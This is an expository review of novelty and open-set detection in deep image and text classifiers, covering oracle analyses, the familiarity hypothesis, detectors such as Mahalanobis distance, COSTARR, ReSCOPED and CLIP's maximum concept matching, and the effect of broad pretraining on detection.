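When a detector fails, either the features lack the necessary information or the detector's score doesn't use it. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) separates these causes with an oracle, a second classifier trained on the network's features, with labelled examples of both known and novel classes. A real detector couldn't have the labelled novel examples, but the oracle's performance shows how well the features could support detection.

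He trained a ResNet-34 on some classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, holding out the others as novel. He also trained a network on all the classes, including the novel ones, and ran an oracle on its features.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (6 known, 4 novel) | CIFAR-100 (80 known, 20 novel) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle, same features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle, features from training on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

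On CIFAR-10, the features contained a good deal of useful information that the maximum logit did not capture. Replacing the score with an oracle improved detection by 0.129, and replacing the features as well added another 0.082. So the network had kept some information irrelevant to its six classes, but not everything it needed to recognise the other four.

The CIFAR-100 result is harder to interpret. Detection reached an AUROC of only 0.809 even when the network's training data included the novel classes. These networks classified CIFAR-100 with about 56% accuracy, so they often confused the classes even when trained with labels for them. Garrepalli also suggests that with more known classes, a novel class is more likely to share features with one of them.

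He then gave the network a second task, which was to reconstruct the original image from its features. This should discourage it from throwing information away. On CIFAR-10, the oracle's AUROC rose from 0.905 to 0.983, but that of the maximum logit rose only from 0.776 to 0.787. The features now held nearly everything needed to recognise the novel classes, and the standard score could use hardly any of it. (In his talk, Dietterich cautioned that the balance between the two tasks had been tuned on labelled test data.)

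An oracle's score is not strictly an upper limit, since a better oracle might find more in the same features. On CIFAR-100, an oracle that learned to name each known class scored 0.803, while the plain version scored 0.789. Li and colleagues ran a linear oracle on the features of DINOv2 ViT-G, a very large model trained on internet-scale data. The oracle fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on a hard set of ImageNet novelties. They call that shortfall irreducible, but this is true only for linear classifiers. Dietterich had already noted that some of the unused information in features may be hard for linear models to reach.

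### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich's interest in the problem came from work on freshwater insects. His group had built a system that sorted photographs of stream insects into 54 classes with about 90% accuracy, as a way to monitor the health of streams. But there are about 76,000 species of freshwater insect, and nets also bring up leaves and small stones. In 2011, the group estimated that a novelty detector set to make both kinds of error at the same rate would wrongly flag 20% of known insects and miss 20% of novel ones, which made the classifier unusable until they could solve the problem.

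In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) suggest that logit-based detectors work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

They contrast this with older data, in which people chose the features. In a table of iris measurements, a species missing from the known classes stands out because its petals are much shorter. Petal length is a sensible measurement for any flower, familiar or not. Each of a network's features instead detects some pattern that was useful in training, and it may not respond when the image contains something else.

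The logit for class k is a weighted sum of these features:

z_k = w_k1 f_1(x) + w_k2 f_2(x) + … + w_kn f_n(x)

A network might recognise monarchs with three features, for orange wings, black veins and white-spotted borders, each with weight 1. A monarch activates them at (2, 2, 2), giving a logit of 6, and a viceroy activates them at (2, 2, 1.5), giving 5.5. If the logits of monarch photographs vary by about a point, that gap is too small to tell the viceroy from a monarch.

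If the network also learns a feature, with weight 3, that responds to a hindwing with no line across it, the monarch activates that feature at 2 and the viceroy at 0. The monarch's logit rises to 12 and the viceroy's stays at 5.5, so the gap grows from 0.5 to 6.5. The network still has no feature for the viceroy's line, but it detects the viceroy because the viceroy doesn't activate a feature that monarchs normally do.

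Suppose instead that the added feature responds to the line itself, with an activation of 2 for the viceroy and 0 for the monarch. If its weight for "monarch" is 0, the logits stay at 6 and 5.5, so the maximum logit doesn't reflect the line even though the network now represents it. A negative weight would make the viceroy easier to detect by lowering its "monarch" logit, but training is unlikely to produce one unless another known butterfly has a similar line.

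### Evidence from activations and blurring

Vaze and colleagues found that feature vectors tend to be shorter for novel images. Dietterich and Guyer then looked at why. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from a known class activated about 10 features above a threshold of 1, and an image from one of the other four classes activated about 6.

This pattern may not hold for every network. PostMax, a later detector, relies on the opposite observation, that novel images have longer feature vectors. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, reviewed the conflicting reports and saw no consistent pattern.

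A low count could also come from the background of the image, so Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing features belong to the object. They used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with an outline around each object. Eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, were the known classes, and seven others, including cats and buses, were novel. They copied each known image and blurred the object in the copy, leaving the background sharp. If blurring changed a feature's activation, the feature must depend at least partly on the object. (The test can miss features that respond to an object's outline, which the blurring left intact.)

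They then took each novel image and calculated how much each group of features lowered its logit compared with an average image of the class it most resembled. For the image with the strongest novelty signal, features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that normally become less active when the object is present, and count against the class, lowered it by 1.1. The other object features together lowered it by less than 0.2.

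That was the most extreme of 857 novel images, but the pattern held across the set. The familiar object features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. But the novel images with the weakest signal, which a detector misses, activated those features *more* strongly than an average known image did.

The maximum logit is a weighted sum of learned features, so it can fall only if features with positive weights become weaker or features with negative weights become stronger. In the experiment, most of the fall came from features with positive weights becoming weaker, and those features respond to the object.

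Dietterich and Guyer also predicted from the hypothesis that the maximum logit would do better than Mahalanobis distance, because it uses only the features that matter for a particular class. It did, by 0.757 to 0.540 on CIFAR-100 and by 0.732 to 0.515 on the hard ImageNet set of Vaze and colleagues. However, distance scores later did well on broadly pretrained networks, so this ranking does not hold in general.

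### Training on eighty more classes

If detection depends on familiar features, a network with more informative features for its known classes should detect novelty better, even if it learned those features from other classes. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by choosing ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as novel. They trained one network on only the known classes and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80, leaving the novel classes out of both training sets. For a fair comparison, they computed each network's maximum logit over only the ten known classes.

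The 80 extra classes raised the AUROC, averaged over five random choices of classes, from 0.757 to 0.886. Vaze and colleagues had gained about as much on TinyImageNet by improving training without adding classes.

The features changed when the number of classes rose from ten to 90. With ten classes, most features were active on 30% to 50% of known images, and none on fewer than 20%. With 90 classes, many more features were rarely active, including five that were active on 2% of images or fewer. This is what one would expect if the network had learned finer distinctions. However, 20 other features had become active on at least 70% of images, and it isn't clear from the experiment what those were for.

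The second network had nine times as many training images and classes, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from variety. Some of the 80 classes also probably resembled the novel ones. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into families such as fish and flowers, and a network that has learned to tell several fish apart already has features that help it distinguish an unfamiliar fish. *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition* (2025) also reports that more diverse features can help classifiers detect unknown classes.

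This result is more useful to the objection than the correlation with accuracy, because it shows that features that help to recognise a novelty can come from classes that are neither novel nor part of the task. Someone had to label 80 other classes, without needing to anticipate the ten novel ones, and the network learned much more about the world than its task required.

Even then, novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, and Mahalanobis distance improved only to 0.588. Dietterich and Guyer suspect that detecting familiarity is an inherent result of learning features from data that lacks the novel classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens surrounded by either vertical or horizontal lines. The cats became almost blind to lines in the other direction. When an experimenter shook a rod, one cat chased it only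 when it was upright and the other only when it was horizontal. The comparison is suggestive, but a cat's visual development is poor evidence about image classifiers.

### Where familiarity should fail

A detector that looks for missing features should raise false alarms whenever something hides them. Dietterich and Guyer used their blurred photographs as an extreme case of a hidden object. The AUROC for distinguishing known from novel objects fell from 0.671 when all images were sharp to 0.540 when they blurred the known objects. Such a detector can therefore mistake a half-hidden dog for a new kind of animal. For a system that stops when its input is unfamiliar, false alarms are safer than missed novel objects, but a car that requested human help whenever a parked van hid part of a cyclist would be impractical.

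They also predicted that small deliberate changes to an image could make a novel object look familiar or a known one look new. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) confirmed both effects on TinyImageNet. It also showed that an attacker who knows which images are novel can almost completely reverse the detector's ranking.

The most worrying prediction for safety is that a familiar object can hide a novel one in the same image, even without an attacker. The familiar object can activate all the features the detector expects, which makes the maximum logit high. A car might therefore mask an unfamiliar object on the road beside it. Dietterich and Guyer did not test this case. They recommend finding the separate objects first and scoring each one, which works only if the object finder can detect kinds of objects that were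 not in its training data. They also propose research into detectors for "interesting image content" of any kind. If such a detector picked out a region that activated few learned features, the region might contain something new.

### Can a detector look for novelty directly?

Two later methods try to use what a familiarity score ignores. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, look for the part of an image that the network fails to account for. They use a B-cos network, a design in which the whole computation for a given image reduces to a single linear transformation. That transformation can be compared with the image itself, and where the two line up, the network has used what is there. Their novelty score is

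G(x) = 1 − cos(angle between x and the network's explanation of x)

The combined score adds a measure of how much of the image is unexplained to a familiarity score, which is the distance from the image's features to the two nearest training examples. It is high if familiar features are missing, if much of the image is unexplained, or both.

Sivaprasad and Fritz tested their combined method on the near-novelty task of Mirzaei and colleagues, which pairs each CIFAR-10 class with its most confusable CIFAR-100 class. It had an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.894 for Mirzaei and colleagues' method. The novelty score helped much more on some pairs than others, raising performance from 0.78 to 0.91 for dogs against wolves but leaving it at 0.83 for trucks against pickup trucks. Sivaprasad and Fritz also report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies, although they used the correct answers to set the thresholds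 for that comparison.

The limit as I stated it does not apply to this method, because G depends on the image as well as on the final features. Two images with identical final features can have different unexplained parts. But for near novelties, Sivaprasad and Fritz compare the explanation with features from late in the network rather than with the raw image, since raw pixels are more useful for detecting scratches and dents than for telling species apart. The score then depends only on those late features. If they have the same distribution for known and novel images, the proof applies again and the AUROC is ½.

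Using the raw image avoids this but makes the score harder to interpret. A network leaves much of any photograph unexplained, including the background and lighting, which differ between two photographs of the same dog. The detector still needs a way to distinguish a new kind of animal from a new background.

COSTARR, the method of Rabinowitz and colleagues, starts from the weights in the final layer. For each class, many weights are close to zero, so the logit ignores the corresponding features, just as the monarch's logit ignored the viceroy's line. Those features may matter for other classes, and a novel image may activate them in ways that no member of the predicted class would. COSTARR therefore puts the raw features side by side with the weighted ones:

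C_m(x) = [f(x), f(x) ⊙ w_m]

Here m is the predicted class and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The method measures the angle between C_m(x) and its average over training images of class m, and converts that angle to a similarity between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the similarity by a rescaled maximum logit.

The butterfly example shows why this can help. Suppose the network has its three original features and a fourth for the line, which has weight 0. An average monarch is at (2, 2, 2, 0) and the viceroy is at (2, 2, 1.5, 2). The viceroy's logit is 5.5 with or without the fourth feature, but including that feature lowers the cosine between the two raw vectors from 0.99 to 0.84.

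Rabinowitz and colleagues measured overall accuracy on NINCO, counting correct labels for known images and correct rejections of novel ones, with a threshold set on other data. COSTARR scored 0.693 on a ResNet-50 and 0.788 on Hiera-H, a much larger network. The maximum logit scored 0.641 and 0.723 on the same two networks.

The proposed explanation for the gain is less certain. On a related measure that needs no fixed threshold, the full method scored 0.812 on Hiera-H, and a version with only the weighted features scored 0.807. The maximum logit, which adds up those weighted features, scored 0.706. So on that network, most of the improvement seems to come from comparing the whole pattern of activations with the class average, and very little from recovering features that the weights suppress. On the ResNet-50, however, removing the raw features lowered the full method's score from 0.699 to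 0.365.

Either way, COSTARR is still subject to the limit. Its weights and class averages are fixed after training, so its score depends only on f(x). Li and colleagues make the same point about detectors that combine distances with logits, which help on some test sets but cannot separate images whose features are indistinguishable. COSTARR can use the viceroy's line only if some feature already responds to it, and a network trained on a class list without viceroys is unlikely to learn that feature unless similar lines were useful for something else in its training.

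## How much does broader pretraining improve detection?

A network is more likely to have a feature for the viceroy's line if it has already learned from thousands of other categories, which is called pretraining. Engineers can then fine-tune the network by training it further on the known classes, or freeze its weights and use its features unchanged.

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet-21k, another name for the full ImageNet database, which has almost 22,000 categories.

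### Early gains on images and DNA

Vision transformers (ViTs) divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. In 2021, Fort and colleagues took ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images as novel. This approach raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96 with the Mahalanobis score. The plain softmax score reached 0.92 on the same network, so most of the improvement did not depend on a better detector.

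Some of the answers still counted as errors were arguably correct. The CIFAR-10 images that the network scored as most familiar included a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. CIFAR-10's automobile class also includes many vans, which are labelled as buses in CIFAR-100.

The researchers roughly estimated human performance by doing a version of the task themselves. They looked at 20 images at a time, drawn from both datasets, and clicked on every image that belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. They averaged an AUROC of 0.96 over 3,780 images, while the best network scored 0.985 with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. This version was easier than the network's main task because the researchers had to remember only ten class names instead of a hundred.

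The network's higher AUROC doesn't mean it made fewer mistakes. A click is a yes-or-no answer, and for such answers the AUROC is the average of the success rates on known and novel images. The average human error rate was therefore about 4%. At a threshold that caught 95% of the novel images, the network wrongly flagged 6.9% of the known ones, for an average error rate of about 6%. Its AUROC was higher partly because it could rank images by degree of novelty.

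Fort and colleagues also tested pretraining on bacterial DNA. The known classes were ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the novel ones were 60 groups discovered after 2016. The test is realistic because 60% to 80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from bacteria that nobody has studied. Fort and colleagues hid 15% of the letters in each sequence, trained a transformer to fill them in, and then fine-tuned it to name the ten known groups. The transformer reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for an earlier convolutional network.

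The DNA result is weaker evidence that broader pretraining improves detection, because the architecture changed along with the pretraining and the pretraining data were fairly narrow. The data consisted of the known bacteria plus unlabelled sequences from a validation set that included 60 groups discovered between 2011 and 2016.

### Higher accuracy is not the whole explanation

The other networks that Fort and colleagues tested suggest that the fine-tuned vision transformers' high accuracy does not fully explain their better detection. Fort and colleagues describe all of the other networks as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and they fine-tuned each on CIFAR-100.

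| Network | Labels in pretraining | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Yes | 90.95% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| ViT-B, fine-tuning stopped early | Yes | 88.71% | 0.931 | 0.888 |
| ViT-B, DINO | No | 88.95% | 0.888 | 0.813 |
| BiT, larger ResNet | Yes | 91.55% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| BiT, smaller ResNet | Yes | 87.01% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| MLP-Mixer | Yes | 90.40% | 0.953 | 0.902 |

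DINO is self-supervised, which means it learns from images without labels. The early-stopped ViT, which was pretrained with labels, had nearly the same accuracy as the DINO network but an AUROC 0.043 higher.

Architecture mattered as well. The larger BiT network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary ViT, but its AUROC was 0.054 lower. The MLP-Mixer did almost as well as the ViT without an attention mechanism, the defining part of a transformer, so attention can't fully explain the difference.

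### The same architectures with and without ImageNet-21k

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several pairs of networks on NINCO. The networks in each pair share an architecture but differ in pretraining, which helps isolate the effect of breadth. Both learned to classify ImageNet's thousand categories, but one trained on ImageNet-21k first. Each cell below gives the result without that pretraining, then with it. The last two columns show FPR95 averaged over NINCO's 64 classes, so lower is better.

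| Architecture | Accuracy | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 81.1% → 86.0% | 69.5% → 51.9% | 60.0% → 27.5% |
| BiT | 78.0% → 82.3% | 78.8% → 67.8% | 83.5% → 50.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4% → 86.3% | 64.7% → 47.2% | 65.8% → 49.6% |
| DeiT3-B | 85.1% → 86.7% | 67.3% → 61.8% | 64.0% → 53.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6% → 86.3% | 69.9% → 51.1% | 63.9% → 62.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.1% → 85.6% | 65.3% → 50.7% | 62.5% → 62.9% |

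With the softmax score, the pretrained network detected novelties better in every pair. The clearest case is EfficientNetV2-M, where pretraining raised accuracy by only half a percentage point but reduced the share of novelties wrongly accepted by almost 15 points. With Mahalanobis distance, the benefit ranged from nothing to more than 30 points.

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes the classifier more accurate, which improves the softmax score, and also produces features that distance-based detectors can use. The BiT network pretrained on ImageNet-21k shows the second effect. It was only 82.3% accurate, but with its best detector it detected novelty better than every network trained on the thousand categories alone, including some that were about 85% accurate.

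*Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five similar pairs using Mahalanobis++, which rescales every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances. In every pair, the network with broader pretraining had a lower average FPR95 across five sets of near and far novelties, by 12 to 20 points. For SwinV2-B, the average fell from 40.1% to 26.9%. Plain Mahalanobis distance had shown almost no benefit from broader pretraining for that architecture on NINCO. Differences in feature length may have hidden the benefit, although the test sets were not the same.

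These are all published networks, and the two in a pair can differ in training recipe as well as data. Krumpl and colleagues found that the recipe alone can greatly affect detection. Still, the benefit appears in both transformers and convolutional networks, and it is larger than the differences in accuracy would suggest.

### More images do not guarantee better detection

ImageNet-21k is small compared with later collections, such as the 400 million captioned internet images used to train CLIP. If the amount of data were what mattered, CLIP's image network, after fine-tuning on ImageNet, should be a better detector than one pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

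On NINCO, CLIP-style pretraining improved detection less than ImageNet-21k pretraining did. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ViT-B networks with several kinds of pretraining. With the best detector for each network, FPR95 (lower is better) was 57.1% with no extra pretraining and 27.5% with ImageNet-21k. Two networks with CLIP-style pretraining scored 49.1% and 53.7%, even though both were slightly more accurate than the ImageNet-21k network. When the CLIP-style networks also trained on about 12,000 ImageNet categories before the final fine-tuning, their FPR95 fell to 40.1% and 39.1%.

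An EfficientNet-B7 trained using JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images, was also more accurate than the ordinary version but worse at detection. Its accuracy was 86.8%, against 84.9%, and its best FPR95 (lower is better) was 55.7%, against 53.7%.

So the kind of pretraining matters at least as much as the amount. Learning to separate thousands of finely divided categories seems especially useful for detecting near novelties, which would also fit the advantage of labels over DINO in 2021. (The comparison is complicated by the fact that most of NINCO's "novel" classes have labels in ImageNet-21k.)

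### Frozen features without labels

All the networks so far had some training on the known classes. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested how well detection works without that training. They kept pretrained networks frozen and gave their detectors examples of the known data without class labels.

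They compared two very different detectors. One was a simplified Mahalanobis distance. Without labels it is impossible to compute a mean for each class, so this version has a single mean μ and covariance Σ for all the known images:

S(x) = −(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

The other, ReSCOPED, looks at the local shape of the data. It trains a small diffusion model on the feature vectors of known images. From this model it estimates s(z), the gradient of the log density at a point z, which gives the direction in which known data become more common and how steeply. It then computes

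T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) = −trace of the derivative of s at z

For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d. Most points drawn from it have T near 1, points far from the centre have much larger values, and the centre has T = 0. The centre has the highest density, but a point there is also unusual because almost no data lie near it when d is large. Real features don't follow this distribution, so ReSCOPED records which values of T are common among known images and treats uncommon values as evidence of novelty.

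Barkley and colleagues ran both detectors on three sizes of DINOv3, a recent self-supervised image model. The known classes were 200 of ImageNet's thousand.

| DINOv3 size | SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | NINCO, Mahalanobis | NINCO, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.714 | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| Base | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.910 |

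Mahalanobis distance did better than ReSCOPED on the small network and worse on the medium one. On the large network they were almost level, with an average difference of 0.005, down from 0.093. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the representation improves.

The agreement suggests that most of the remaining error comes from the features, but doesn't prove it, since two detectors can miss the same information. An oracle like Garrepalli's, trained on labelled novel images, would show how much of that information the features contain, but Barkley and colleagues did not run one.

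The table is also weak evidence about breadth, because the three networks share the same pretraining data and differ in size. Comparing three generations of DINO at the same size is a closer test, since the data and training method changed between them. Newer pretraining helped overall. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 0.895 for the first generation to 0.952 for the second, then fell to 0.923 for the third.

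Increasing the size of DINOv3 did not improve its detection of gross novelty. From the small model to the large one, AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.970 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but fell from 0.997 to 0.983 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

### Pretrained language models as detectors

Barkley and colleagues repeated the experiment with text, using three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model. Each model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), and the researchers averaged these into one vector for the whole text.

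One test, CLINC150, uses requests to a virtual assistant, and the novel ones have a purpose that isn't on the assistant's list. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.856, 0.867 and 0.903 from the smallest model to the largest. ReSCOPED scored almost the same at each size. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.791 on BERT, a language model from 2018, and the best fine-tuned BERT detector in the comparison scored 0.821.

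In the other test, the known texts were film reviews and the novel ones came from other sources. ReSCOPED's score rose from 0.764 on the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.949 on the largest, just below Mahalanobis distance at 0.951. But Mahalanobis distance on frozen BERT scored 0.965, higher than either detector on any Qwen3 model.

A likely reason for the difference is that an unlisted request resembles the listed ones, whereas a text from another source can differ from a film review in both subject and style. BERT's features may already be good enough for this coarser distinction. That would match the image results, where larger networks helped with near novelties but not with house numbers. Qwen3 differs from BERT in size, data and design, so we can't tell from these scores which of the three caused the difference in results.

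A detector like this could be practical for a system that refuses unfamiliar requests or passes them to a person. A language model computes the vectors the detector needs while processing the prompt, so the system could act before the model writes anything. On the largest Qwen3 model tested, ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds on a single graphics card.

### Do the features still need fine-tuning?

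In 2021, Fort and colleagues found that fine-tuning was important for detection. They plotted the features of sunflowers, turtles and automobiles, with automobiles as the novel class. A frozen ViT separated the three well, but Mahalanobis distance singled out the automobiles only after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. When the detector received one labelled image of each novel class, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.887 to 0.987.

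Using frozen features, Barkley and colleagues came close to Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned results. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED with the large DINOv3 scored 0.943, compared with Fort and colleagues' 0.962. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it scored 0.969, compared with 0.985.

Some of that progress came from using a larger network. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the ViT-B that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned in 2021 scored 0.984. In tests by Barkley and colleagues, a frozen DINOv3 of the same size scored 0.923 with Mahalanobis distance, and an older frozen ViT-B, pretrained with labels, scored 0.869. Better pretraining therefore closed part of the gap, but the fine-tuned model still scored higher at equal size. The comparison is loose because Fort and colleagues used class labels to compute their distances and Barkley and colleagues did not.

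The choice of distance can also make frozen features look worse than they are. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, compared many pretrained image models using relative Mahalanobis distance:

RMD_k(x) = MD_k(x) − MD_0(x)

MD_k is an image's squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class k, and MD_0 is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of all known images, using their overall covariance. If a photo shows a dog against an unusual background, a broadly pretrained network may have many features that respond to the background, which would place the image far from both the class means and the overall mean. Subtracting MD_0 from MD_k removes much of this shared effect, so the difference is a better measure of whether the animal fits a known class.

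On NINCO, this change helped most with networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's thousand categories. Two of them, including a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts. Fort and colleagues had used a similar ViT with the ordinary distance, which may have made fine-tuning seem more necessary than it was.

De la Jara and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With ImageNet's thousand categories as the known classes, SigLIP 2, a frozen image-text model, had an FPR95 of 87.3% with Mahalanobis++ and 46.7% with relative Mahalanobis distance. Even the lower figure is much higher than the 27.8% of a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on those thousand categories. So we can't yet say that frozen features are generally as good as fine-tuned ones for ImageNet.

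### Why did Mahalanobis distance improve?

Dietterich and Guyer found that Mahalanobis distance did barely better than guessing on the hard ImageNet set, and they took this as support for the familiarity hypothesis. Four years later, a version of Mahalanobis distance that doesn't use class labels scored 0.865 on SSB-hard.

The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Barkley and colleagues had only 200 known classes and used a much larger network with different training. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found a similar reversal within a single study. On a ResNet-50 trained only on the thousand ImageNet categories, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 85.9% of novelties, compared with 72.4% for the softmax score. On the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, it accepted 27.5%, compared with 51.9% for the softmax score.

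The butterfly example suggests why. Suppose a network has a feature for the line on the viceroy's hindwing. Monarchs almost never activate it, so its variance among monarchs is only 0.04, but a viceroy activates it at 2. If the features are uncorrelated, this deviation lowers the Mahalanobis score by ½ × 2²/0.04 = 50. The viceroy also activates the feature for white-spotted borders slightly less than monarchs do. That deviation is 0.5 in a feature with variance 0.25, so it lowers the score by only 0.5.

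Mahalanobis distance can therefore use features that are irrelevant to the known classes, while the maximum logit mostly cannot. A network trained only on those classes has few such features, and broad pretraining adds more. The familiarity hypothesis could be right about networks trained only on the known classes but less complete for broadly pretrained ones.

An experiment by Janiak and colleagues fits this explanation. They sorted the directions in feature space by how much the known images vary along each one, then computed distances using only some of them. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k detected novelty best when they kept only the half with the least variation. An unfamiliar feature would stand out most in those directions because known images hardly differ along them.

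But pretraining doesn't guarantee this. The SwinV2-B and EfficientNetV2-M networks in Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison had the same broad pretraining, but Mahalanobis distance was more than 10 points worse than the softmax score on both. Janiak and colleagues also found that Mahalanobis distance was unreliable across pretrained models, and that a model more than 10 percentage points more accurate than another was often no better at detection.

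### Information from earlier layers

Every detector in these comparisons computes its score from the network's last features or outputs. If the last layers discard the viceroy's line, an earlier layer may still represent it. De la Jara and colleagues tried to recover such information by tracking each image's representation through the network's layers.

For each known class, they calculated the average feature vector at every layer, which gives a typical route through the network. They then measured how far an image deviates from the route of the class it most resembles, and trained a small predictor to use the deviation at one layer to estimate the deviation at the next. Large prediction errors mean the image has taken an unusual route. They added this signal to existing detectors without using any novel images for training.

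Across 38 frozen networks and four sets of known classes, adding the signal to Mahalanobis++ lowered the average FPR95 from 24.8% to 19.2% for far novelties, but only from 42.9% to 40.8% for near novelties. De la Jara and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to near novelties often following the typical route of the class they resemble, which leaves less to detect at any layer.

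## How can an image-text model detect novelty from class names alone?

Every detector described so far needs at least unlabelled images of the known classes. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, can work from a list of class names instead. If an engineer types in the names of a hundred butterfly species, the same frozen network can both identify those species in photographs and score how well a photograph fits the list. Researchers call this zero-shot detection.

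CLIP had done well in the survey by Galil and colleagues, which gave reason to expect that it could detect novelty from class names alone. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines an image as novel if its class is missing from the list of names, whether or not that class appeared in CLIP's pretraining data.

### Images and words in one space

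CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on captioned images from the internet. In each batch, training pulled an image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and pushed it away from the vectors of the other captions. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between an image vector h and a text vector e:

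cos(h, e) = h · e / (‖h‖ ‖e‖)

A cosine can be anything from −1 to 1, but CLIP's cosines fall within only a small part of that range. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) put the typical value at about 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatched pair.

CLIP can classify an image by encoding a short phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a monarch", and picking the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. These text vectors serve as the output layer's weights do in an ordinary classifier, so changing the task only requires changing the phrases. Like an ordinary classifier, though, CLIP will pick a name even when none fits.

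### Maximum concept matching

Ming and colleagues turned this classifier into a detector with a method called maximum concept matching (MCM):

1. Put each of the K known names into the phrase "this is a photo of a …" and encode it, giving text vectors e_1 to e_K.
2. Encode the image, giving h.
3. Compute the cosine s_i between h and each e_i.
4. Apply a softmax to the K cosines and take the largest result as the detection score.
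5. Accept the image if its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise treat it as novel.

The score is

S_MCM(x) = max_i exp(s_i/τ) / [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

where τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences. Ming and colleagues used τ = 1.

For example, suppose the list has three butterflies and the cosines come out as follows.

| Photograph | "monarch" | "ringlet" | "cabbage butterfly" | MCM score |
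|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.354 |
| Viceroy | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.351 |
| House number | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.336 |

With three names the score can't fall below 1/3, and the house number scores close to that because no name fits it better than the others. A threshold of 0.345 would reject the house number but accept the viceroy. Raising the threshold to 0.352 would reject the viceroy, but also any monarch slightly less typical than this one.

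(The names are enough to compute the score but not to set the threshold. Ming and colleagues chose a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, which means having some.)

Given ImageNet's thousand class names, MCM wrongly accepted 42.7% of novel images as known, averaged over four test sets of wild species, scenes and textures. A vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet using Fort and colleagues' recipe accepted 45.1%. A larger CLIP reduced MCM's figure to 38.2%, and averaging the text vectors from five differently worded phrases reduced it to 35.2%. When the known classes were car models, MCM accepted only 0.08% of the same kinds of novel images.

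Those are all far novelties. For a nearer test, Ming and colleagues took ten ImageNet classes as known and 20 similar ones as novel, with pairs such as dogs and wolves. MCM accepted 5.0% of the novel images, while Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image features accepted 78.3%. This is impressive, but the list had only ten names, and MCM makes more errors with longer lists. On the four sets of far novelties, its error rate was 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes, 32.6% with a hundred, and 42.7% with all thousand.

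### Naming the novel classes

In 2021, before any of these methods existed, Fort and colleagues ran an experiment that separates what CLIP's features contain from what a list of names can get out of them. They used CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the novel ones. When CLIP had only the hundred known names, the AUROC was 0.695. They then gave it the ten novel names as well and scored each image by the share of softmax probability that went to the known names:

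S(x) = Σ_known exp(s_i/τ) / [Σ_known exp(s_i/τ) + Σ_extra exp(s_j/τ)]

The AUROC rose to 0.947. They had shown CLIP no new images and changed none of its weights.

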